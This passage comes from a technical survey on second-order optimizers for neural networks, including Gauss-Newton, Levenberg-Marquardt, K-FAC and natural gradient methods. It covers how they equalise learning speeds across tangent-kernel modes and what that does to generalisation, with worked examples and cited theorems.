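Δθ = −η JᵀK⁻¹r.

Adeoye, Petersen and Bemporad (2024), in *Regularized Gauss-Newton for Optimizing Overparameterized Neural Networks*, describe the result as a closed-form solution to regression with the tangent kernel. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2019) had built an optimizer on the same idea in *Gram-Gauss-Newton Method*. Gradient descent on a wide network solves a kernel regression slowly, so their optimizer solves the current regression outright at each step. The formula also replaces the huge matrix JᵀJ with K, which has only one row per training output. For a batch of 128 examples and a network with one output, K has 16,384 entries.

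Because the equation dr/dt = −r does not contain the kernel, it holds in any basis, including the Fourier basis, even if the kernel modes look nothing like waves. It also holds if K changes during training. When modes rotate, gradient descent transfers error from fast modes to slow ones, but under Gauss-Newton all modes decay at the same rate. Under Levenberg-Marquardt, each kernel mode has its own decay rate, so an error at one frequency decays at a mixture of rates if it is spread over several modes.

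Buffelli and colleagues proved a related result without assuming a constant kernel. They showed that replacing the pseudo-inverse with any matrix J⁻ satisfying JJ⁻ = I keeps the loss on the same path, up to an error proportional to the learning rate. Different steps in parameter space can therefore have the same effect on the training outputs but different effects on predictions for new data.

For losses other than squared error, the curvature of the loss can differ across the network's outputs. Zhang, Martens and Grosse (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, show that if the optimizer still uses plain JᵀJ, its guaranteed speed depends on how unequal this curvature is. Generalised Gauss-Newton corrects for the inequality and becomes Newton's method on the outputs. Take a two-class problem in which the network gives the correct class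 probability p. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the raw score is −(1 − p) and the curvature is p(1 − p), so the full step raises the score by 1/p. At p = 0.01, this is a step of 100, far outside the region where any local approximation is accurate. Classifiers therefore need damping or small steps even when J is well behaved.

### Conditions for equal speeds

The equation dr/dt = −r requires the rows of J to be linearly independent. Otherwise, some nonzero pattern v of residuals satisfies Jᵀv = 0, and no small parameter step can reduce the error along v. A network with fewer parameters than training outputs always has such patterns. Gauss-Newton then reduces, at rate 1, only the part of the residual that small parameter changes can affect.

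Khodakarami, Oommen and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral bias in physics-informed and operator learning*, do not address this condition. Their derivation of equal rates inverts JᵀJ, but it also assumes that the network has more parameters than data, in which case JᵀJ has no inverse. Using the pseudo-inverse instead fixes the argument for a finite training set. But they also write the loss as an integral over a continuous domain, which is equivalent to having infinitely many training points. A network with p parameters can change its output in at most p independent ways, so the equal rates can hold only for the part of the error that those changes can correct.

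Full rank is hardest to establish for nonlinear differential equations. In *The Challenges of the Nonlinear Regime for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Bonfanti, Bruno and Cipriani (2024) study networks trained to solve an equation by reducing how far they violate it and its boundary conditions at chosen points. They proved that Gauss-Newton gives every mode a rate of 0 or 1 in a network of any width. For linear equations, earlier theory rules out the zeros when the network is wide. That theory doesn't apply to nonlinear equations, because Bonfanti and colleagues proved that their kernel is random at the start and changes during training even at infinite width. Checking the rank numerically is also impractical because J is too badly conditioned. Their theorem therefore doesn't determine how many modes Gauss-Newton leaves untrained.

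**Precision.** Rounding has a similar effect to missing rank. A single-precision number carries 24 binary digits. If the eigenvalues of K halve from each frequency to the next, those beyond roughly the 24th are smaller than the rounding error in the largest, and the cutoff has to discard them. Double precision only moves this limit to about the 53rd. The limit matters most for smooth activations such as tanh, whose eigenvalues can fall exponentially. The discarded modes are typically the highest frequencies, so Gauss-Newton learns nothing above a certain frequency, whereas gradient descent slows gradually as frequency rises.

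Gauss-Newton also needs the linear approximation to stay accurate over the long parameter steps that weak modes require. A step of length s in the best direction for mode i changes the outputs along that mode by only √λᵢ·s, so Gauss-Newton must move the parameters by 1/√λᵢ to remove an error of size 1. For the last mode in the table, that distance is about 32, compared with 0.03 for one step of gradient descent at η = 1. J is likely to change over such a distance, and the step then no longer has its intended effect. Levenberg-Marquardt with μ = 0.01 moves the parameters by about 2.9 for the same mode, and by at most 1/(2√μ) = 5 per unit of error for any mode.

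Wider networks allow longer steps. Zhang and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers on two classes of handwritten digits, tracing how the outputs changed as the length of one natural-gradient step increased from 0 to 1. With 6,000 units per layer, the path closely matched gradient descent directly on the outputs. They made the same comparison with 100 units per layer, where there is less theoretical reason to expect a match.

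**The full training set.** A step computed from a batch B satisfies J_BΔθ = −ηr_B, which controls the outputs on that batch only. For the other examples, C, the change is

Δf_C = −η K_CB K_BB⁻¹ r_B,

where the subscripts pick out blocks of K. This is kernel interpolation from the batch, and it can undo progress that earlier batches made.

Two very similar training examples show how mini-batches slow Gauss-Newton. Let K have 1 on its diagonal and 0.99 off it, so its eigenvalues are 1.99 and 0.01. Full-batch Gauss-Newton with η = 1 fits both examples in one step. With batches of one example, fitting either example disturbs the fit to the other. Each pass multiplies the remaining error by 0.99², so a 100-fold reduction takes about 230 passes. Full-batch gradient descent needs about 915 steps for the same reduction in the slower mode. Mini-batch Gauss-Newton is still faster here, but its speed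 again depends on the smallest eigenvalue.

Cai and colleagues find the same dependence in their theorem for mini-batches. They compare the mini-batch updates to the Gauss-Seidel method, which solves a set of linear equations by satisfying a few at a time. In their bound, the fraction of the error that each pass is guaranteed to remove is only of order λ₀²/n², where n is the number of examples and λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel.

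Results in practice have been mixed. Cai and colleagues trained a 32-layer network to estimate people's ages from photographs, using batches of 128 and a damping of 0.3. The training loss came close to zero within 30 passes through the data, much sooner than with stochastic gradient descent. Buffelli and colleagues used exact Gauss-Newton steps without such damping on image classification, and even the training loss soon stopped improving because each step overfitted its batch. Damping may account for part of the difference, though the tasks and networks also differed.

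### Convergence theorems for wide networks

Wide networks meet the full-batch conditions because each parameter has to move very little. Zhang and colleagues proved that Gauss-Newton reaches zero training error if J has independent rows at the start and changes little nearby. "Little" has a precise meaning here. Within a distance 3‖r₀‖/√λ_min of the initial parameters, J may change by less than √λ_min/6, where r₀ is the initial residual and λ_min the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel. For a small enough constant η, the residual after k steps then satisfies

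‖rₖ‖² ≤ (1 − η)ᵏ ‖r₀‖².

This rate contains no eigenvalue. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the largest learning rate the theory allows rises from order 1/n for gradient descent to a constant.

Cai and colleagues obtained a stronger rate for smooth activations with full steps, η = 1. If the network has m hidden units, the residual after one step is at most C/√m times the square of the previous residual, for some constant C. A full step would remove the entire residual if the model were exactly linear, so the remaining residual comes from the error of the linear approximation. This error grows with the square of the step length and shrinks as the network widens.

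Damped updates need a further condition. Cayci (2024), in *A Riemannian Optimization Perspective of the Gauss-Newton Method for Feedforward Neural Networks*, uses the curvature matrix

M = (1 − ρ)JᵀJ + ρI,

where ρ between 0 and 1 sets the damping. A mode with eigenvalue λ then decays at the rate λ/(ρ + (1 − ρ)λ). For a constant ρ, the guaranteed speed stops depending on the smallest eigenvalue only if ρ is no larger than roughly that eigenvalue. This agrees with the table, where the mode below the damping is the slow one. An optimizer with a fixed, convenient damping constant has no such guarantee.

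All of these theorems require very wide networks. Zhang et al. and Cai et al. need at least order n⁴/λ₀⁴ hidden units, which for 100 examples and λ₀ = 0.001 is about 10²⁰ before constants. For mini-batches, Cai et al. need order n¹⁸/λ₀¹⁶. Cayci's bound grows more slowly, as the inverse square of the smallest eigenvalue. In each case, the training time no longer depends on the smallest eigenvalue, but the required width does. Cai et al. acknowledge that practical networks are far narrower, and they present their theorems more as motivation for the method than as justification.

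Cayci also covers networks with fewer parameters than training outputs. The outputs such a network can produce form a curved surface of lower dimension, and Gauss-Newton flow is steepest descent along that surface. Without damping, it converges exponentially to the best predictor the network can represent near its initial parameters, at a rate that does not depend on the conditioning of JᵀJ. The restriction to parameters near their initial values keeps this result close to the lazy regime as well.

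Much less theory exists for networks that learn features. Equal speeds require only that the rows of J stay independent throughout training, not that the kernel stay constant. Buffelli and colleagues assume this independence. They report that Arbel and colleagues (2023) assumed only that the rows are independent at the initial parameters. Gauss-Newton is then well defined until the parameters leave some neighbourhood of that point, and Arbel and colleagues gave further conditions under which it continues indefinitely. They worked in the mean-field regime, a limit of wide networks in which features change, and their experiments used small models and synthetic data. Jiang and colleagues describe convergence in the rich regime as largely an open question.

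### Approximations by layer

Approximating JᵀJ with a separate block for each layer ignores the interactions between layers. This may seem to discard too much to preserve equal speeds, but in a very wide network it discards nothing that matters for them. Let J_l hold the derivatives with respect to layer l. The preconditioned kernel is then a sum over the L layers,

Σₗ J_l (J_lᵀJ_l)⁺ J_lᵀ.

If each J_l has independent rows, every term equals the identity and the sum is L·I. Each layer's step alone would correct the whole residual, so the combined correction is L times too large, and a learning rate of 1/L fixes that. Karakida and Osawa proved that the isotropic condition holds in this way for infinitely wide networks. They confirmed the predicted curves in a three-layer network with 4,096 units per hidden layer, trained on 100 images of the digits 0 and 7. Even with a suboptimal learning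 rate, the block method converged faster than gradient descent did at its best learning rate.

A more detailed curvature approximation does not always work better. Karakida and Osawa also analysed one that includes interactions between neighbouring layers. It satisfies the isotropic condition for networks of 3, 4, 6 or 7 layers but becomes singular for 5 or 8 layers. In their five-layer experiment, training diverged as the damping approached zero.

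K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) simplifies further by approximating each block as the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients that flow back to its outputs. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so K-FAC only needs to invert the two smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries, while each smaller matrix has a million.

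Karakida and Osawa proved that K-FAC keeps equal speeds in wide networks with a single output, no bias terms and linearly independent inputs, which requires at least as many input coordinates as examples. Zhang and colleagues treated the more usual case of fewer coordinates than examples, for a network with one hidden layer. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs. In a wide enough network, the residual on example i shrinks almost independently of the others, at a speed proportional to

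xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ.

This number is larger for inputs that point in directions few other examples share. The remaining differences are therefore between examples, and the guaranteed rate depends on the conditioning of XᵀX rather than of K. Zhang and colleagues show that applying a suitable linear transformation to the inputs and then rescaling them to equal length removes this dependence too. These guarantees all apply to networks close to the lazy regime. Practical versions of K-FAC also add damping to both factors.

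### Diagonal scaling and SOAP

Adam's diagonal scaling cannot equalise the learning speeds of different frequencies because it ignores interactions between parameters. The circle provides an example, using the one-hidden-layer ReLU network with output weights of ±1, bias terms that start at zero, and only the hidden layer trained. Averaged over the circle, the diagonal entries of JᵀJ are 1/(4m) for every weight and 1/(2m) for every bias term. Dividing by them changes the overall learning rate and shifts the balance between weights and bias terms by a factor of two, but the eigenvalues still fall as 1/k². The information about frequency is in the off-diagonal entries, which measure how much the effects of different units overlap.

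Adam's scaling is not exactly this diagonal, but it is also limited to one scaling factor per parameter. Karakida and Osawa found numerically that entry-by-entry diagonal approximations do not satisfy the isotropic condition.

Dolean gives a cleaner example, using local ReLU features and a loss based on the energy of a Poisson problem. The lowest frequency is the slowest, and with 65 features the predicted ratio between the fastest and slowest frequencies is 441. Away from the boundary the diagonal entries are equal, so a diagonal preconditioner leaves the ratio at 441. A preconditioner that also includes the interactions between neighbouring features lowers the predicted ratio to 1. The measured improvement was smaller. In a training run with a similar model, the spread in learning times fell from 11.0 to 4.4.

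SOAP applies Adam's per-coordinate scaling in rotated coordinates. For each weight matrix with gradient G, it computes the eigenvectors of running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG, rotates the gradient into those directions, applies Adam's scaling, and rotates the result back. The scaling can then account for some of the correlations between weights in the same layer. However, the rotated directions are singular modes of recent gradients, not frequencies of the learned function. SOAP also uses gradients of the loss and never forms the Jacobian J, so its construction does not guarantee equal learning speeds.

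### Iterative solvers and quasi-Newton methods

Some implementations keep the exact JᵀJ but solve for the step only approximately, usually with the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of J and Jᵀ with vectors. This method tends to resolve directions with large eigenvalues first, so stopping it early has much the same effect as damping, and the network still learns the modes with small eigenvalues slowly.

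Quasi-Newton methods instead estimate curvature from the history of training. If a step s changed the gradient by g, the BFGS method updates its curvature matrix B so that Bs = g. Each update corrects the estimate in at most two directions. L-BFGS, the low-memory version, stores only the most recent pairs of s and g. Its matrix is a multiple of the identity plus a correction whose rank is at most twice the number of stored pairs. With ten pairs, it can rescale at most 20 directions and scales all others equally, as gradient descent does. Self-scaled Broyden methods keep a full matrix and rescale it before each correction. They can accumulate information about many more directions, but their memory use grows as the square of the number of parameters.

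Bonfanti and colleagues point out that even a full matrix may not be enough. Under suitable conditions the BFGS estimate approaches the true Hessian, but how quickly depends on the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue, which is typically tiny in physics-informed networks. The optimizer may therefore need an impractical number of steps before its estimate is good enough to start training the high modes.

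Khodakarami and colleagues report that the choice of activation function matters less under SOAP than under first-order methods, and very little under self-scaled Broyden. Activations affect how fast the kernel's eigenvalues decay, so we would expect this if those optimizers had made the eigenvalues less important. The evidence is indirect, though, because the paper's derivation of equal rates uses the exact JᵀJ, and a quasi-Newton method builds up its approximation during training.

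## Theory: what equal learning speeds do to error on new data

The learning speeds derived so far describe the outputs only at the training inputs. Error on new data depends on the outputs everywhere else, which the same linear model also determines.

### Predictions at a new point

Take a network in the lazy regime whose output starts at zero everywhere, and suppose that its kernel matrix K on the training inputs X is invertible. For a new input x, let K(x,X) be the row of N numbers ∇f(x)·∇f(xᵢ), which extends the kernel to x. Under gradient descent with small steps,

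df(x)/dt = −K(x,X) r.

The residual starts at −y and decays as r(t) = −e^(−Kt) y, where e^(−Kt) has the same eigenvectors as K and the eigenvalues e^(−λᵢt). Integrating from 0 to t gives the prediction of gradient descent:

f(x,t) = K(x,X) K⁻¹ (I − e^(−Kt)) y.

Gauss-Newton moves the parameters by −ηJᵀK⁻¹r, which puts an extra K⁻¹ in front of the residual, and the residual itself decays as −e^(−t) y. Its prediction is therefore

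f(x,t) = (1 − e^(−t)) K(x,X) K⁻¹ y.

As t grows, both expressions approach K(x,X)K⁻¹y, as does Levenberg-Marquardt with any damping. *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) derives this shared limit for linear models trained by gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent or a form of Newton's method restricted to the span of the data.

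Training ends at the interpolant that requires the smallest movement of the parameters. This interpolant has little fast oscillation between the training points, because the kernel has small eigenvalues at high frequencies and such oscillation would require a large movement. Suppose the inputs are ten evenly spaced points on a circle, the eigenvalue at frequency k is 1/k², and the targets come from a cosine of frequency 1. Cosines of frequency 9, 11, 19, 21 and so on take the same values at those ten points. The interpolant divides the amplitude among all these frequencies in proportion to their eigenvalues, which puts 97 per cent at frequency 1. If the targets come from a cosine of frequency 4, only 57 per cent stays at frequency 4 and 25 per cent goes to frequency 6. These shares are the same for gradient descent and Gauss-Newton, so Gauss-Newton removes the order of learning but keeps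 the kernel's bias toward smooth functions between data points.

This holds only for the exact method. If an optimizer uses a separate curvature block for each layer, and each layer's own kernel K_l is invertible, the same calculation gives the endpoint (1/L) Σₗ K_l(x,X)K_l⁻¹y. This is the average of the interpolants the L layers would reach if each trained alone, and it generally differs from the exact method's endpoint.

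In this model, stopping Gauss-Newton early cannot improve the accuracy of a classifier that assigns classes by the sign of its output. Time enters the Gauss-Newton formula only through the factor 1 − e^(−t), so the predicted function has its final shape from the first step and then only grows in height. Its sign at each input therefore stays the same after that step, and so do the classifier's decisions.

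### Early stopping with two modes

A small example shows how much the order of learning can matter. The training targets contain a strong kernel mode with eigenvalue 1 and amplitude 1, and a weak mode with eigenvalue 0.01 and amplitude 0.5. Gradient descent and Gauss-Newton stop at t = 5. Levenberg-Marquardt with μ = 0.1 runs until t = 5.5, when it has fitted the strong mode as well as the other two methods.

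The table gives the squared error summed over the two modes, measured against the true values at the training inputs. If the weak mode is noise, its true amplitude is zero, so any part of it the network has fitted counts as error. If it is signal, the part the network has not yet fitted counts as error.

| Method | Strong mode fitted | Weak mode fitted | Error if the weak mode is noise | Error if the weak mode is signal |
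|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 99% | 5% | 0.0006 | 0.226 |
| Levenberg-Marquardt, μ = 0.1 | 99% | 39% | 0.039 | 0.092 |
| Gauss-Newton | 99% | 99% | 0.247 | 0.00006 |

When the weak mode is noise, Gauss-Newton has a higher error than Levenberg-Marquardt even if training stops at the best time for each. Gauss-Newton fits the same fraction of both modes at every moment, so its lowest error is 0.2, reached at t = 1.6 with 80 per cent of each mode fitted. Levenberg-Marquardt can reach an error of about 0.019.

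If the weak mode is signal, gradient descent is only slower, since it can still reach the low error of Gauss-Newton by training until t = 500. But Gauss-Newton never reaches an error as low as gradient descent had when it stopped if the weak mode is noise. This assumes that noise is mainly in the weak modes. Gradient descent also fits noise in the strong modes early, so stopping early cannot remove it.

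### When stopping early does not help

Even gradient descent does not always benefit from early stopping on noisy labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, 2026) solve a classification problem in which most labels follow a linear rule and a fraction ε are set by coin toss. They study gradient descent with a fixed kernel, in the limit where the number of examples and the number of input coordinates grow together.

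In that limit the kernel matrix behaves like the sum of a linear part, which fits the rule, and a multiple of the identity. The identity part lets the model memorise random labels by raising or lowering its output at each training input, while hardly changing its output at new inputs. The shape of the error curve depends on the kernel only through the ratio b of the identity part to the linear part. At the end of training, the predictor weights each direction of the input space by s/(s + b), where s measures how much the training inputs vary along that direction.

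It follows from their formulas that the best possible weighting is s/(s + b*), with

b* = (1 − a²)/a² and a = (1 − ε)√(2/π).

With 20 per cent random labels, b* is about 1.45. If b is smaller than b*, the final predictor puts too much weight on weak directions. Gradient descent learns those directions last, so stopping early helps. If b is larger, the test error falls throughout training, but a different kernel would do better. At b = b*, the interpolant has a lower test error than stopping early achieves with any kernel in the family.

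Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analyse only gradient descent, but the formula for Gauss-Newton lets us extend their result to that method. Starting from zero output, Gauss-Newton makes the same decisions as the final interpolant from its first step. It therefore has higher error on new data than gradient descent stopped at the best time when b is below b*, but not when b is at or above b*.

Their motivation came from an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained networks on 2,800 cats, 2,800 dogs and 1,400 automobiles, and gave each automobile a random cat or dog label. Small and shallow networks became worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the automobiles. Larger, deeper convolutional networks reached their lowest test error after they had fitted every automobile's random label, and that error hardly rose afterwards. The kernel theory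 reproduces this pattern but does not explain how a deep network learns features that behave like a well-chosen kernel. The two-mode example may therefore overstate what large image models lose when they learn all modes at the same speed.

### Curvature from the whole population

Exact Gauss-Newton shares an endpoint with gradient descent because it takes its curvature from the training inputs. Amari and colleagues worked out what happens with other preconditioners in linear regression with more parameters than examples. Let the rows of X be the training inputs. Starting from zero, a fixed invertible preconditioner P leads to

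θ_P = PXᵀ(XPXᵀ)⁻¹y,

which is the interpolant with the smallest value of θᵀP⁻¹θ. With the sample Fisher, every step remains a combination of training inputs, and only the gradient-descent interpolant has that form.

The population Fisher in this model is Σ, the covariance matrix of the inputs over the whole data distribution. Natural gradient descent with this Fisher sets P = Σ⁻¹, so among the solutions that fit the training points, it finds the one that minimises θᵀΣθ, the average squared output over that distribution.

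For example, a model might have two parameters and one training example, x = (1, 0.1) with target 1. Across the population, the two input coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances 1 and 0.01. Gradient descent ends at θ = (0.99, 0.099), which relies almost entirely on the high-variance coordinate. Natural gradient descent ends at (0.5, 5), where each coordinate contributes half of the prediction. The average squared errors on new inputs are as follows.

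| Source of the target | Gradient descent | Natural gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only, true parameters (0, 0) | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Signal in the high-variance coordinate, true parameters (1, 0) | 0.0002 | 0.50 |
| Signal in the low-variance coordinate, true parameters (0, 10) | 1.96 | 0.50 |

Gradient descent is nearly perfect if the high-variance coordinate carries the signal, and worse than natural gradient descent otherwise.

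### Bias, variance and alignment

Amari and colleagues proved general versions of these comparisons for large models. They split the expected error into variance, which comes from noise in the labels, and bias, which would remain without that noise.

Among the preconditioners Amari et al. (2021) consider, the inverse population Fisher gives the lowest variance at the end of training. With d parameters, n examples and label noise of variance σ², that variance is σ²/(d/n − 1). It equals σ² with twice as many parameters as examples, and a tenth of σ² with eleven times as many. Misspecification, where no linear model can reproduce the target exactly, has much the same effect as extra label noise. They proved this for a target that depends partly on unobserved inputs, and also found it in simulations where the target has a quadratic term.

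The preconditioner P that minimizes the bias depends on the true parameters. Suppose these are random with covariance Σ_θ, which has the same eigenvectors as Σ. The best choice is then P = Σ_θ. If the true parameters are equally large in all directions, P is the identity, so gradient descent has the lowest bias. If they are concentrated in directions where the inputs vary little, so that Σ_θ = Σ⁻¹, natural gradient descent has the lowest bias. For the family Σ_θ = Σ^r, the method with the lower bias switches from natural gradient descent to gradient descent at some r between −1 and 0. Since Σ_θ isn't known in advance, we can't use the theory to choose one optimizer for every task.

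Varma and Hassibi (2025), in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, reached a similar conclusion for interpolants that minimise any convex function of the parameters, whereas Amari and colleagues considered only quadratic functions. The lowest achievable error depends on the ratio of parameters to examples, the noise, the spectrum of the input covariance and the distribution of the true parameters.

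Low bias and low variance usually require different preconditioners, so a compromise can work better than either extreme. Amari and colleagues considered parameters of equal size in all directions and varied the preconditioner gradually from P = I to P = Σ⁻¹. Variance fell throughout, while bias rose over at least part of the range. At moderate noise levels, an intermediate preconditioner gave a lower total error than either endpoint. One family they used, (αΣ + (1 − α)I)⁻¹, amounts to damping, so in this setting damping is useful for generalisation as well as stability. Another, Σ^(−α), includes the inverse square root, which resembles the scaling in Adam.

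Early stopping can reverse this ranking. Variance grows throughout training for every preconditioner analyzed, so gradient descent can have the lower error if each method stops when its error is lowest, even when natural gradient descent would have the lower error at the end of training. This reversal occurred in simulations with a misspecified target and equally large true parameters.

Preconditioning can also make the error on new data fall faster, a separate benefit from lowering the final error. For kernel regression, Amari and colleagues analysed the preconditioner (Σ + αI)⁻¹, where Σ is here the population covariance of the kernel features and α is tuned to the smoothness of the target. With n training examples, this method reaches the best possible rate of error in a number of steps proportional to log n, while gradient descent needs a number proportional to a power of n. In a typical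 case, where the kernel's eigenvalues fall slightly faster than 1/k², that power is about 2/3. With a million examples, gradient descent would then need on the order of 10,000 steps and the preconditioned method about 14, ignoring constant factors. Both methods have to stop early to reach this rate.

### The student-teacher check

Amari and colleagues tested the predictions on neural networks using CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a teacher network on half of the training data and used its outputs as targets for a student network with one hidden layer, which trained on examples from the other half. To approximate the population Fisher, they used 100,000 unlabelled inputs, some made by altering existing pictures. They measured test error once the training error fell below 0.2 per cent of its initial value.

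The results followed the linear theory:

- **Label noise.** As they added noise to the targets of 1,024 examples, both methods got worse, but gradient descent got worse faster.
- **Misspecification.** They replaced the teacher with a 20-layer residual network, which a small student can't imitate exactly. The longer this teacher had trained, the better natural gradient descent did by comparison, until it overtook gradient descent.
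- **Alignment.** They built teachers by perturbing the student's initial parameters. Natural gradient descent won when the perturbation favoured directions in which the student's Fisher was small.

When Amari and colleagues estimated the Fisher from fewer unlabelled inputs, the test error moved towards that of gradient descent, as the theory predicts for a preconditioner that approaches the sample Fisher. Intermediate preconditioners again did best at some noise levels. But on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, natural gradient descent had a higher error than gradient descent at every noise level when each was stopped at its best point. The researchers also caution that the alignment effect is hard to observe in practical training on real data. That test used an artificial teacher, so it is the weakest of the three confirmations.

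### The whitening theorem

Wadia and colleagues are more pessimistic about second-order methods, and they start from a different question: which information about the inputs can reach a trained model at all? They consider any model with a fully connected first layer whose initial weights have no preferred direction. The later layers and the loss can take any form. They proved that if (stochastic) gradient descent trains the model, its predictions depend on the inputs only through the sample second-moment matrix

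G = XXᵀ,

which holds the inner product of every pair of examples, including the test examples, and through the training labels.

The proof follows the first layer's activations, Z = XW, where W holds the first-layer weights. At initialization, rotating all the inputs together does not change the distribution of Z, so the distribution depends only on the inputs' lengths and the angles between them, which G records. A step of gradient descent changes Z by −ηG ∂L/∂Z, which involves the inputs only through G, since the later layers depend on the inputs only through Z. The change in a test input's activations depends on its inner products with the training inputs, which G also contains.

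Whitening is a linear transformation of the inputs that makes every nonzero eigenvalue of XᵀX equal to 1. It removes correlations between input coordinates and gives every direction equal variance, which speeds up training. It also removes information from G. If there are at least as many input coordinates as examples, whitening the training and test inputs together turns G into the identity matrix. Every pair of different examples then has inner product zero, so a test photograph of a cat is no more similar to the training cats than to the training trucks. The model's predictions therefore contain no information about the correct test labels.

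If the transformation uses only the training inputs, the network can still generalise to some extent. The training block of G is again the identity, so the later layers learn nothing about the structure of the inputs, but the first layer can interpolate linearly between training examples.

When there are more examples than coordinates, whitening removes only part of the information in the data. Wadia and colleagues count how many numbers are enough to determine the distribution of predictions. For 200 examples with 100 coordinates each, whitening lowers the count from 15,050 to at most 10,000. For 10,000 such examples, it lowers the count only from 995,050 to 990,000, so whitening should do little harm when examples greatly outnumber coordinates.

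The link to second-order methods is exact for linear least squares. The Hessian is XᵀX, and a Newton step on the original inputs changes the predictions in the same way as a gradient-descent step on whitened inputs. Very wide networks are linear in their parameters, so the equivalence extends to them, but Newton's method then whitens the gradients ∇f(xᵢ) instead of the raw inputs. These gradients have one coordinate per parameter, and wide networks usually have more parameters than training examples. Wadia and colleagues therefore predict that second-order methods harm generalization in wide networks even on large data sets, and their image-classification experiments support this for unregularised methods.

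### Reconciling the two accounts

The theorem that Newton's method destroys information is compatible with the result that Gauss-Newton and gradient descent end at the same function. Wadia and colleagues explain why in their analysis of linear models. Whitening with the training inputs changes the path but not the endpoint, because the inner products between whitened training and test inputs still contain the interpolation weights K⁻¹K(X,x). Whitening can hurt test error when training stops early, as in the two-mode example. In their linear experiments, the test errors with and without whitening became indistinguishable after long training.

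Whitening the raw inputs of a nonlinear network changes its tangent kernel, which depends on the inner products of the inputs, and therefore changes the solution that training reaches. Gauss-Newton leaves the kernel unchanged, so a poor result with whitened images is not direct evidence against it.

The other important difference is which inputs supply the curvature. In a linear model with more parameters than training examples, the outcomes are these:

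| Inputs used for the curvature | Function at the end of training | Effect on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | Same as gradient descent | Differs only if training stops early |
| Training and test inputs, linearly independent | Zero at every test input | No generalisation |
| Whole population | Interpolant with the smallest average squared output | Least error from noise; bias depends on alignment |

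The last two rows come from the same rule. A preconditioner built from a set of inputs leads to the interpolant with the smallest average squared output on that set. If the set consists of the training and test inputs, and the model has enough parameters to fit them all separately, this interpolant is zero at every test input, which removes all of the noise and all of the signal there. If the set is the whole population, the model does not have enough parameters to be zero everywhere except at the training points, so part of the signal survives.

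Much of the disagreement between the two papers therefore concerns when training stops and which data the curvature comes from. Amari and colleagues find an advantage at the end of training with population curvature, while Wadia and colleagues find harm under early stopping with curvature from the training set, or with curvature that includes the test inputs. The advantage is also harder to obtain in practice, because Amari and colleagues show that the error from estimating Σ falls only as the square root of d/N, where N is the number of unlabelled inputs, so N has to be well above the number of parameters. Optimizers that assume a structure for the Fisher, such as K-FAC, need less data and may come closer to the population version if their assumption is accurate.

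### Noise from small batches

Noise can come from the choice of batch as well as from the labels. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) studies a quadratic loss with this batch noise in each gradient. In a direction whose curvature is a hundredth of the largest, Newton's method takes a step 100 times as long as gradient descent does, so it removes the initial error about 100 times as fast. But the longer step also multiplies the gradient noise by 100, which adds 10,000 times as much noise to the loss at each step.

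Larger batches reduce the noise without changing the curvature. Dang and colleagues proved that stochastic gradient descent can therefore do better than Newton's method with small batches and worse with large ones, even when each uses its best learning rate and momentum. The two-mode example has no noise, so it describes only full-batch training.

The steepness of the spectrum also matters. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports simulations of a teacher model that varied this steepness and measured the exponent with which the loss decreased as the model grew. From the flattest spectrum to the steepest, the exponent dropped from 0.30 to 0.01 for gradient descent, but only from 0.35 to 0.20 for full natural gradient descent. Every run lasted 2,000 steps, so gradient descent may have needed more steps to learn the weak directions. The result supports preconditioning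 when the number of steps is fixed, but it does not establish that preconditioning gives a lower final loss with longer training.

### Networks that learn features

Once the kernel changes during training, Gauss-Newton and gradient descent can end at different functions. Arbel, Menegaux and Wolinski (2023), in *Rethinking Gauss-Newton for learning over-parameterized models*, trained a student network with 5,000 hidden units on 500 points from a teacher network with 5. With large initial weights, both methods generalised no better than a model that trained its output layer alone, which suggests lazy training. Both generalised better with small initial weights, so Gauss-Newton can learn useful features.

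Larger steps gave gradient descent better hidden features but gave Gauss-Newton worse ones. With small steps, Gauss-Newton improved its hidden layer first, while the training and test errors barely changed, and fitted the output layer only near the end. Arbel and colleagues found this by freezing the hidden layer at various points in training and refitting the output layer. Gauss-Newton's small-step features were sometimes better than those of gradient descent, but training took longer. In the linear model, by contrast, a smaller step changes only the training time. The experiments used small networks and synthetic data, and the paper gives no theory for the effect.

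Yoshida and Nitanda (2025), in *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?*, extended the theorem of Wadia and colleagues to general preconditioners. If a matrix P preconditions each neuron in the first layer, the model depends on the inputs only through XPXᵀ. When P is the p-th power of the input covariance, a direction with variance v receives a weight proportional to v^(p+1) in this matrix. Gradient descent (p = 0) therefore gives more weight to high-variance directions, whitening (p = −1) weights all directions equally, and p = −2 gives more weight to low-variance directions.

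For a single ReLU unit trained on the whole population, they proved that every p reaches the same loss but that a larger p makes the unit more sensitive to high-variance directions. They also trained small networks on 200 noisy examples with ten input coordinates. Values of p near 0 overfitted less when the signal was in the one high-variance coordinate, and more negative values overfitted less when it was in the one low-variance coordinate. This is the same alignment result that Amari and colleagues found, but in networks that can learn features.

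*On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning* (2025) makes a stronger theoretical case for preconditioning. It analyses two standard models of feature learning, in which the learner must find either a linear representation or a single informative direction. When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, stochastic gradient descent learns the features suboptimally, and a preconditioner for each layer corrects this. Adam's scaling and batch normalisation, which standardises activations within each batch, help only slightly. Earlier analyses had mostly assumed inputs with equal variance in all directions, which hides the problem.

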